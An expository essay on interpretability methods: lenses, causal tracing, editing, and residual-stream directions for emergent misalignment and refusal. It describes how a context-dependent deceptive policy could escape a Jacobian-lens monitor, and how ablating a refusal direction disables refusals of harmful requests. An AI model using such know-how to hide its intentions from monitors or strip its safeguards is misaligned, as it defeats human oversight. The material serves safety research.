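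Hewitt's note puts a normalisation step at the end of the MLP, so the MLP's output isn't linear even in its own hidden units. This supporting point doesn't apply to pre-norm models, which normalise before the MLP. Their MLP output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each hidden unit. The main argument still holds, because each unit's activation depends nonlinearly on the residual stream.

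The best reply is that adding vectors to the stream often works. Researchers can use it to change a model's sentiment or its willingness to refuse, and the changes often carry through the later layers in a fairly orderly way. Hewitt grants this, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that behave this way. Hewitt also grants that predictions are log-linear in the last layer, meaning that each token's log-probability is a linear function of the final vector, apart from a term shared by all tokens. But Hewitt rejects treating the architecture as evidence that a method works.

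Successful steering doesn't automatically support the lens, either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the two on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, in six models. The steering vector for each task was the average residual stream on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, while the logit lens failed to reach 10% at any layer, even when any of its top ten tokens could count. The reverse happened in only three. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. A restricted version of the tuned lens closed one of 14 such gaps.

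The comparison isn't quite even, because Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering, and the added vector may have supplied an instruction that those runs lacked. For most tasks, a steered answer also counted if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. But the vectors decoded into incoherent lists of tokens even when they steered with over 90% accuracy, so a direction can control what a model does without resembling any of the words that result.

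### Words that come later

The logit lens is designed to read the next token, but a model often looks up information long before using it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example of a sentence beginning "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up basketball at the word "Jordan", when the next word is "plays".

Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens to find such content. It measures how a small change in the stream at layer $l$ and token $t$ would affect the final stream at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

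$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens multiplies the residual stream by the matrix $J_l$ before decoding it as usual. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that a change at layer $l$ reaches the final layer unaltered. The two lenses diverge in earlier layers but agree closely in the last several, where measurements show that the running-sum defence is roughly right.

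In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top reading was "orange" over a range of layers, then switched to the rest of the word in the final layers. So an aim unrelated to the current word can be readable, at least when a single word can express it and the model is following an instruction to keep it in mind.

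The Jacobian lens has blind spots of its own. Barez and colleagues note that it works mainly at the level of single tokens and is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the averaging favours. For a direction $v$, the strength of the lens's response is

$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

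where $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the effect is over later tokens, and $\rho_c$ how similar it is in different contexts. If a direction makes "Sorry" more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, its effects cancel and the lens shows nothing. A deceptive policy that depends on context could cancel in this way.

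### Values without a word

A refusal can begin with "Sorry", "I", "Unfortunately" or a question about why the user wants the invoice. A direction that makes all these openings slightly more likely might never bring any of them near the top of a lens's list. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, warns that information a model relies on may not appear as a top-ranked token. Other properties besides the next token can be recovered from the stream with probes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists sentence structure and truthfulness among those that earlier researchers found.

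Some values might show up only over many choices. Suppose a model writing a report slightly favours one company. At 200 places where either of two words would fit, this preference raises the chance of the more flattering word from 50% to 55%. At any one place, the lens would show an ordinary near-tie. The expected number of flattering words rises from 100 to 110, which is within the normal variation for a single report. Over 100 such reports, the excess would be unmistakable, but a reader could then find it without the lens by counting words.

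A goal may still leave indirect traces. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses the logit lens to study what models compute while writing meaningless filler. It suggests that a capable judge could infer an intention to deceive from related words that rank high in the lens's output. Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" in the Jacobian lens's readings of a model trained to write malicious code. *Reading Between the Dots* predicts that detection will be harder when the relevant words never appear, or when training has made the computation look like harmless token activity.

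Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how a property can guide a model's words without appearing in the lens. They had a model read a passage set in the past and predict how it continued. The prediction was in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the top readings of the Jacobian lens. When they gave the model the same passage but asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model was reading. Similarly, a model could decline to help with fraud without any word for fraud or honesty appearing in the lens unless someone asked about it.

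## What it takes to show that a behaviour is located somewhere

When researchers say that a behaviour is located in some part of a model, they may mean that a probe can read the relevant property there, that changing that part is enough to change the behaviour, or that the model cannot produce the behaviour without that part. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

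### Two layers and a threshold

Suppose layers A and B each add 1.5 to a refusal score when a user asks for a forged invoice, and nothing when a request is harmless. The model refuses if the score exceeds 1.

| Change to the network | Score for a forged invoice | Does it refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| Delete A | 1.5 | Yes |
| Delete B | 1.5 | Yes |
| Delete both | 0 | No |
| Make A subtract 1 | 0.5 | No |

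A probe works at both layers, since each outputs 1.5 for fraud and 0 otherwise. Changing either layer alone can also change the behaviour. An engineer can stop the refusals by making one layer subtract 1, or make the model refuse harmless requests by having one layer always add 1.5. But the model would still refuse fraud if either layer were removed and the other kept. An auditor who probed and edited only layer A would have good evidence that refusal is in layer A, and a colleague could collect equally good evidence for layer B.

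Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, requiring the behaviour to occur when only that component is active. Both layers pass that test too, because 1.5 is above the threshold.

With a threshold of 2, deleting either layer ends the refusals, and adding 1.5 at one layer no longer makes the model refuse a harmless request. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare cases like these to OR gates and AND gates. Activation patching overwrites some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another. Copying from a forged-invoice run into a harmless run tests whether the activations are sufficient for a refusal, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. At a threshold of 1, the sufficiency test picks out both layers and the necessity test picks out neither. At a threshold of 2, the results are reversed.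 A researcher who runs only one test could therefore miss both layers.

Readability is the weakest of the three claims, since a probe can find information that the network never uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also use refusal as their example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that if a probe predicts refusals from a layer, this shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If an intervention at the layer causes refusals, this shows that intervening there changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that this is the model's refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new prompts designed to get around refusals.

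### Redundant layers in real models

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found something close to the two-layer example in how models write plus and minus signs. They collected worked solutions in which a model's only error on a determinant or calculus problem was one wrong sign. They replayed each solution up to that sign and used the logit lens to measure how far the written sign's score exceeded the other sign's at each layer. In five models, this gap was largest in the last quarter of the layers in 70–100% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

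Removing the sign's direction from the output of any one layer had almost no effect, except at the last layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Removing it from five layers together cut the lead by 4.25 points in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen-2.5-72B on determinants, more than removing it from any of 40 random sets of five layers did. A randomly chosen set of five would have a 1 in 41 chance of producing a larger cut than all 40 others.

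Agarwal and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by subtracting the direction at these layers. On new problems, this flipped 93% of wrong minus signs in Llama, the most responsive case, but only about 4% in Phi-4. Phi-4's signs appeared just as late in the network as the other models'. Its median lead on determinants was 17.8 points, and ablating the 15 layers that contributed most reduced it by only 1.34. They had predicted the failure in Phi-4 before scoring the new problems. They suggest that layers that always push towards minus are easier to steer than layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already selected. That doesn't fit Llama, which responded most even though they classify it as a pure amplifier.

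Subtracting the direction also flipped 131 of the 138 minus signs that Llama had written correctly on determinants. So the researchers had found where the model writes minus signs, not where it makes mistakes. Similarly, an edit that stops a model from refusing to forge invoices may affect only what makes it start a reply with "Sorry".

### Tracing facts and editing them

The best-known test of whether locating something in a model helps with editing it was done on facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly.

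They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original MLP outputs at one token, in a window of five neighbouring layers, and see how much of the probability returns:

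$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring the layers around layer 6 brought the probability back to 0.47, the effect there would be about 0.51.

The researchers mainly edited facts with ROME, a method that treats an MLP's second weight matrix as a memory. The matrix receives a vector that identifies the subject and outputs a vector that carries facts about it. ROME changes the matrix so that the same input produces a false fact, such as that the Space Needle is in another city. The researchers applied ROME at nine layers between the first and the last, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

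ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places there. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit score at layer 6 was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

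Those two percentages exaggerate the result somewhat. Scores were nearly perfect at every layer but the last, so most of the variance must lie between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But the result also held where scores varied more. When the researchers fine-tuned a single layer to strengthen a fact the model had already learned, the choice of layer explained only 38.3% of the variance, and tracing added one percentage point. They tried five editing tasks and four methods, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The largest gain came in a task they designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to give the true answer despite noise added to the subject.

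To check whether the result arose because each fact is spread across every layer, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and got nearly the same result. They also set activations to zero instead of restoring them, which is closer to a test of necessity, and again found almost no correlation.

Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They thought this would be surprising, because earlier work had found that swapping layers freely does great damage. It is less surprising given the experiments on swapping neighbouring middle layers.

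Later work mostly agrees with them about tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing places the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt is worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied ordinary language models and models that fill in masked words. The layers where tracing found facts overlapped with the best layers for editing but did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying the edits.

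### Random attention heads and truthfulness

Facts are very different from values, but Wang and Veitch (2025) ran a similar test on truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several truthful and false answers.

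Wang and Veitch followed an earlier method called inference-time intervention. They trained a probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote, they added a fixed vector to the output of each of these heads, equal to the head's average output on truthful answers minus its average output on false ones. This worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads, judged on both truthfulness and informativeness. They repeated the comparison with 16 random sets of heads, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 60 million tries.

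So the claim that truthfulness is in those heads passed a test against random controls, but the test was biased because the probe and the added vector came from the same activations. In heads where the two kinds of answer are hard to tell apart, the probe is poor and the vector is mostly noise, so the random heads received worse edits. A fair comparison would use the best possible edit for each set of heads.

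Wang and Veitch searched for it by training. For a question $x$ with a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$, let $\pi_0$ be the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. The edit shifts the odds towards the truthful answer by

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}$$

and training minimises the sum of $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ over all the pairs. (The paper prints this as a maximisation, which must be a slip.) They tried values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5, so the target for $h$ ran from 5 down to 1, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and 2.7. A fixed target keeps the edit from pushing the model further than necessary and making its answers less informative.

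The edit also has to stay within the chosen heads. Let $o$ be the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, joined into one vector of 4,096 numbers, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns them into the attention part's correction. The edit replaces $Wo$ with

$$W\big(o+(a\cdot o)\,b\big)$$

The edit adds the vector $b$ to the heads' outputs, scaled for each token by the number $a\cdot o$. Each head has 128 entries in $b$, and setting these to zero for all but the chosen heads confines the edit to those heads. Training adjusts $a$ and the remaining entries of $b$. This amounts to a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

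Optimised edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as an edit that could use every head in the model, but optimised edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. The success of the edits at the chosen heads therefore doesn't show that truthfulness is located there. Wang and Veitch then drew 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit for each. Edits at five of these heads matched the edit to the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

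A successful edit is evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made only if the edit would probably have failed elsewhere. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads held truthfulness, and an edit there was certain to work. If edits also worked at 5 of every 24 other heads, a success at one head would raise the chance that it held truthfulness from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 214.

The edits were less local than "a single head" suggests, though, because only $b$ was restricted. The vector $a$ could still read all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at one head could use information from the other 31. The heads also differed. Of the 24, 19 did not match the full edit, and the probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage when the model ranked given answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that truthfulness may not be localizable at all, but their experiments edited heads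 rather than removing them, so they don't show whether the model normally needs the 16.

### Why so many places are sufficient

In a residual network, a layer that plays no part in refusals can still be made to control them, because its output is added to the same sum as the other layers' outputs. In the two-layer example, suppose there is also a third layer that normally leaves the score unchanged. Editing that layer to subtract 3 would stop the refusals.

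A rough calculation suggests how common such places should be. Let $g$ be the gradient of some behaviour's score with respect to the residual stream at a given layer, so that adding a small vector $\delta$ changes the score by about $g\cdot\delta$. The most efficient $\delta$ points along $g$. An attention head in Alpaca-7B can write in only 128 independent directions out of 4,096. If those were random, the part of $g$ within the head's reach would have about

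$$\sqrt{128/4096}\approx 0.18$$

of its full length. An edit through a random head would then need to be only about 5.7 times as large as the best unrestricted edit. Real heads don't write in random directions, and large edits can set off nonlinear responses in later layers. Even so, few heads should be powerless.

An edit has to affect the token where the model answers. ROME probably failed at GPT-J's last layer because it mainly changes what the MLP writes at the subject's token, and there is no later attention to carry that change to other tokens. In Park and Jo's masked models, edits worked over a broad range of layers but much less well at tokens after the subject. The choice of token can therefore matter more than the choice of layer.

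An edit can also succeed through a pathway that the model never normally uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes such a case from work by Makelov and colleagues. For a simple example, suppose the first coordinate of the stream is 2 for a forged invoice and 0 for a harmless request, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always 0 in unedited runs, but a later layer would trigger a refusal if it rose to 1. A researcher takes the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and copies the component along $v$ from the forged-invoice run into the harmless one. The stream changes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and the model refuses. On a real forged invoice the second coordinate is 0, so any refusal must have another cause, even though the edit makes it look as if $v$ carries the model's reason for refusing.

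### How large a set, and which prompts

Whether a behaviour looks localized also depends on how many components the search may include. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of code models' tendency to write Python when nobody specifies a language. They measured the probability of tokens that open Rust, C# or PHP code minus the probability of tokens that open Python code.

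The researchers first replaced each attention head and MLP with its average output to see which mattered most. They kept the top 12 and copied their activations from, say, a Rust prompt into a matching Python prompt, adding components one at a time until the set produced 90% of the full effect. To count as localized, a set had to move the model towards the other language and beat 30 random sets of the same size after a correction for the number of tests.

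With a limit of 12 components, only 1 of 15 combinations of model and language passed, CodeLlama-7B with Rust. With a limit of 40, that one and five others passed. Depending on which limit it used, a paper would have reported that the preference is almost never localized or that it often is. Kumar and colleagues recommend giving results for a range of limits.

A few sets differed significantly from the random ones but in the wrong direction, making the model more likely to write Python. In each case, the search had found no compact set and had returned all its candidates. So a statistically significant difference from random sets isn't enough by itself to show that a behaviour is located in a set.

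The choice of prompts mattered even more. The gap between matched prompts was about 1.6 when the researchers wrote them so that the next token had to reveal the language, and about 0.01 on ordinary programs. The ordinary programs were measured wherever they happened to end, and the model was seldom about to write a keyword there that would reveal the language. The small gap therefore doesn't show that the preference almost vanishes in real code. A measure of honesty could fail in the same way if it were taken at tokens where the model had nothing to be honest or dishonest about.

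### The case for localization

Some components still matter more to a behaviour than others. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) identified units in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed specific to one language and shifted each towards its average value on other languages. The damage to the target language measured 1.395, compared with 0.013 when the same number of random units in the same layers were shifted by the same relative amounts. Because the size of the disturbance was matched, the difference must come from the choice of units.

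A matched control can also undermine a claim about location. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that removing particular groups of components lowered accuracy about as much as removing the same number at random, so the damage seems to depend on how much one removes.

Other controls are harder to interpret. *DV-Lens* (2026) edited selected columns of weight matrices and succeeded 30.82% of the time, compared with 3.13% for random edits of the same size to other columns. But the control changed both the columns and the direction of the edit, so the gap can't be attributed to the columns alone. Editing random heads also seemed ineffective in Wang and Veitch's work until the edits were improved, so a fair control would optimise the edit at the random columns too.

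Occasionally a claim passes nearly every test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied a model that tracks a changing state under the rules of two small algebraic groups. For one group, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the measured effect. Cutting matched connections did not remove the effect, restoring the original connection brought the effect back, and the result held on separate data. For the other group, no single component removed more than 24%, and four connections together removed 68.7%. The state took up only one or two dimensions of the residual stream in both cases, so a property can have a simple representation even when the computation that updates it is spread across several components.

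The main reply to Hase and colleagues is that causal tracing picks out the wrong components. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed that training only the components chosen by tracing and similar methods often did no better than training the whole model. They argue that these methods favour components that turn a fact into an answer, and that editing those components leaves the fact in the residual stream, where other components can extract it. They instead looked for the MLPs that retrieve the fact. For athletes and their sports, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at naming the sport rose quickly. Edits confined to these MLPs held up better when the questions were changed to multiple choice, and retraining on half of the edited facts brought back less of the other half. Editing random sets of components with the same number of weights worked less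 well.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports similar results from making a model that reads text and images forget particular people. Updating the MLPs that mattered most in causal tests erased a good deal and kept most other knowledge, while updating random MLPs lost both. Attention also scored highly in tracing, but updating it erased very little.

All these studies have to infer where the information is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this by choosing the location in advance. They trained models to memorise personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Most of the model's weights were eligible to store these details, but each group's details could change only its own 5% of them. The researchers then ran existing methods for removing such details and measured how often a weight from the right set showed more sign of change than a weight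 from outside it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The most accurate existing method scored 51.5%, while a method given the correct location scored 91.5%. Even so, the existing method suppressed email addresses almost as well. After further training on other personal data, fewer email addresses resurfaced with the informed method, but the two methods held up equally well for phone and licence numbers.

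Location can therefore make a removal more durable, at least when there is a definite location to find. Boglioni and colleagues imposed one and acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be so localized. They also point out that comparing two localization methods shows only whether they agree. Park and Jo found that tracing, a gradient-based method and disabling MLPs all located facts in roughly the same place, but that place was not exactly the best one to edit. Agreement is more convincing when the methods test different claims, such as readability and necessity.

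### Evidence for the location of a value

Suppose a developer says that a model's unwillingness to help with fraud is in 16 of its attention heads. The evidence required depends on what the developer wants to do. To strengthen the tendency, the developer only needs an edit that works and does little other damage. It hardly matters whether editing other heads would have worked equally well. If the developer wants to monitor the tendency by watching those heads, they need to show that the model can't lose or regain it through the rest of the network. Wang and Veitch say that this would take evidence that the location is unique, or at least necessary.

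In either case, the behaviour needs a broad test that goes well beyond forged invoices and includes wordings not used to choose the heads. It should also include both harmless requests and refusals unrelated to fraud, since otherwise the developer may have found only the heads that begin refusals, much as Agarwal and colleagues found layers that write minus signs.

The developer should then compare the 16 heads with many random sets of 16 at similar depths, putting equal effort into optimising the edits for each set, and measure what share of the random sets do as well. If one in five do, it is fair to conclude that the tendency can be changed from many places, however the average random set performs. Repeating the comparison with 8, 32 and 64 heads would show whether the result depends on the number chosen. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) set its criteria before any run. One was that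 a localized edit with at most a third of the trainable parameters must either do as well as full fine-tuning or cause less collateral damage. Anyone making a claim about a value could also set criteria in advance.

It is harder to show that the 16 heads are necessary. Deleting them should end the refusals, deleting random sets of heads should not, and restoring the 16 heads' normal outputs should bring the refusals back. If the refusals continue after the deletion, the heads may be redundant or later layers may have compensated, so the developer would have to delete other components along with them. Nobody can try every combination, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Even if deleting the 16 heads ends the refusals, a little more training might bring the refusals back through other heads, so the developer should test for that before claiming that monitoring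 these 16 is enough.

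## Values as directions that many layers share

Edits at many attention heads can change the same behaviour, probably because every head adds to the same residual stream. A value might therefore be located in a direction in the stream rather than in any one layer. Suppose ten middle layers each push the stream $x$ a little way along a direction $v$ when a request looks fraudulent, and later layers cause a refusal when $v\cdot x$ is large. Deleting one of the ten would remove about a tenth of the push, and the model would probably still refuse. Removing $v$ from the stream at every layer would stop the refusals.

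### Finding a direction and removing it

Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting one average from another. They run the model on two sets of text, such as misaligned and aligned answers, and average the stream at layer $l$ over each set. If the averages are $\mu_l^{+}$ and $\mu_l^{-}$, the difference-of-means direction is

$$v_l=\frac{\mu_l^{+}-\mu_l^{-}}{\|\mu_l^{+}-\mu_l^{-}\|}$$

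To remove it, they subtract the stream's component along $v_l$, which is called projecting it out.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and averages (7, 6) on misaligned answers and (4, 2) on aligned ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The misaligned average has a component of 9 along $v$, and the aligned average has a component of 4. Projecting out $v$ sends both averages to the same point, (1.6, −1.2). The two averages always coincide after this projection because they differ only along $v$, though individual answers can still differ in other directions.

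Projection sets the component to 0, but its usual level in aligned answers is 4, so projection can push a model past its normal state. The direction also includes everything else that differs on average between the two sets. If the misaligned answers are shorter and ruder, $v$ will partly represent brevity and rudeness.

### A direction for misalignment

Some of the best evidence for a shared direction comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The resulting tendency covers many topics, as a value does, and researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

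In a post on the Alignment Forum, Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) described fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, a 48-layer model, on bad medical advice, using 336 LoRA adapters spread over every layer. After fine-tuning, 18.8% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each answer and computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer.

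They then added these directions to the original chat model, one layer at a time. This caused misaligned answers at layers 12 to 31, and up to 50% of answers were misaligned when the direction was added at a central layer. For the removal tests they trained a smaller variant, with rank-1 adapters on the MLPs of only nine layers.

| Fine-tuned model | Direction removed | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
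|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 9 adapters | Each layer's own | 11.25% | 0% |
| Medical advice, 9 adapters | A single one for all layers | 11.25% | 1% |
| Extreme sports, 336 adapters | A single one from the medical model | 20.2% | 4.5% |

The last result is the most striking because the direction came from a model trained on different data with far fewer adapters. But about a fifth of the misalignment remained, so the two models' tendencies may not be identical.

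Removing a direction at one layer has less effect than removing it at every layer. In a model whose only adapter was at layer 24, removing the direction there cut misalignment by 76%, while removing it at every layer cut misalignment by 98%. Later layers, whose weights training had not changed, probably rebuilt some of the missing component from the rest of the adapter's output.

### Two vectors with one effect

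That single rank-1 adapter can write only one vector $b$ to the stream, multiplied by a number that varies from token to token, so $b$ is a steering vector learned in training. It makes the model misaligned, as the difference-of-means direction does, but Soligo and colleagues found that the two have a cosine similarity of only 0.04. Two random directions in the stream's 5,120 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude, so these two are only slightly more alike than chance.

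They suggest two explanations, and found some support for each. One is that both vectors contain the same important direction along with a lot of noise. Removing the difference-of-means direction from $b$ itself reduced misalignment by 30%, although a similarity of 0.04 means the removed component was only 4% as long as $b$. This component evidently matters far more than its size suggests, but most of the adapter's effect must come from the rest of $b$. Removing the direction from the stream at the same layer reduced misalignment more, perhaps because it also removed the original model's own component along that direction.

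The other explanation is that later layers make the effects of the two vectors similar. Suppose a later layer doubles the sum of the first two coordinates and adds the result to the third. Steering with (1, 0, 0) then changes the stream by (1, 0, 2), and steering with (0, 1, 0) changes it by (0, 1, 2). The vectors are at right angles, but their effects have a similarity of 0.8. In Qwen, the similarity of the downstream effects reached 0.42, well above the level for random vectors. Soligo and colleagues attribute the convergence to nonlinearities, though a linear layer is enough to produce convergence in this example.

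Successful steering therefore doesn't identify the direction a model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from experiments in which many geometrically different vectors had indistinguishable effects on behaviour. The removal results are better evidence, since removing an arbitrary direction would rarely make a model behave well. They show that misalignment depends on something along this direction, but they don't show that the direction represents only misalignment.

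Soligo and colleagues computed separate directions for misaligned answers about gender, medicine and money, and found that these overlap heavily with the general misalignment direction, with similarities from 0.65 to 0.95. Steering with the gender direction made all the misaligned answers sexist. They acknowledge that the gender direction may simply combine general misalignment with the topic of gender.

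The nine adapters of the medical model also had different effects. Two seemed to produce bad medical advice in particular, and six seemed to produce misalignment in general. The researchers found the same division when they steered with subsets of the adapters. Layers that write to a common direction in the stream can therefore still specialise to some extent.

### Why training finds a general tendency

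A model trained on bad medical advice could have learned to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that this narrow solution exists and has its own linear representation. The model could learn it when they added a KL-divergence penalty to the training. But the general solution had a lower loss, was more robust to perturbations, and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pre-training. One plausible reason is that only the narrow solution has to detect medical questions as well as produce bad advice.

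Its influence on pre-training text suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something the model already has. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer. They then steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

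The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that narrow training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Because these characters also behave badly in other ways, the model becomes broadly misaligned.

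However, no single feature reproduced the behaviour of a fine-tuned model. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, the model scored 54% for recommending illegal acts and 0% for factual errors, while a model trained on obviously wrong health advice scored 96% and 84%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) adds that training on bad advice weakens features linked to the model's usual role as an assistant. Restoring the most important of these features brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested. Yet many of the features best at restoring good behaviour did little harm when researchers turned them down in the original model. Protecting against misalignment and causing it therefore seem partly separate, which a single scale from aligned to misaligned would not predict.

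Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the original Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The answers were identical token by token, so differences between the two runs could not come from the answers' length or wording. In each of four domains, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions. The sets of directions from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

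Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased. Removing them throughout fine-tuning lowered the share from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But removing these directions also kept the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so they may be necessary for playing a bad adviser of any kind. Removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

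This is much less than Soligo and colleagues achieved. Nadaf removed directions found in the original model at three layers, while Soligo and colleagues removed directions found in a misaligned model at all 48 layers. Their comparison of one layer with all layers suggests that the number of layers explains some of the gap. Alternatively, fine-tuning may create further ways for misalignment to affect answers.

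Other evidence on the stability of these structures is mixed. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* describes strong similarities between the weight changes that different harmful datasets produce. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that internal representations drifted back and forth during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and suggests that some of the reported misalignment reflects quirks of the datasets and tests.

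### Refusal needs more than one direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing one difference-of-means direction largely disabled chat models' refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency, which made refusal a standard example of a behaviour that depends on a direction.

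Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to control refusal instead of taking them from averages, and found cones of directions that worked. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are two edges of such a cone, any mixture $\lambda_1 b_1+\lambda_2 b_2$ with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive, also controls refusal. They also showed that directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, since a later layer can read one and write the other. They set a stricter test, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected across layers, and still found several directions that passed.

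In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, both for requests it should refuse and for harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

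When the direction for harmful requests was removed, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the model still declined about 30–50% of requests that were vague, exceeded its abilities or treated it as a human. Steering by adding directions had hidden this difference, so an auditor who used only that method could have concluded that all refusals have one cause.

### Does the direction stay the same across layers?

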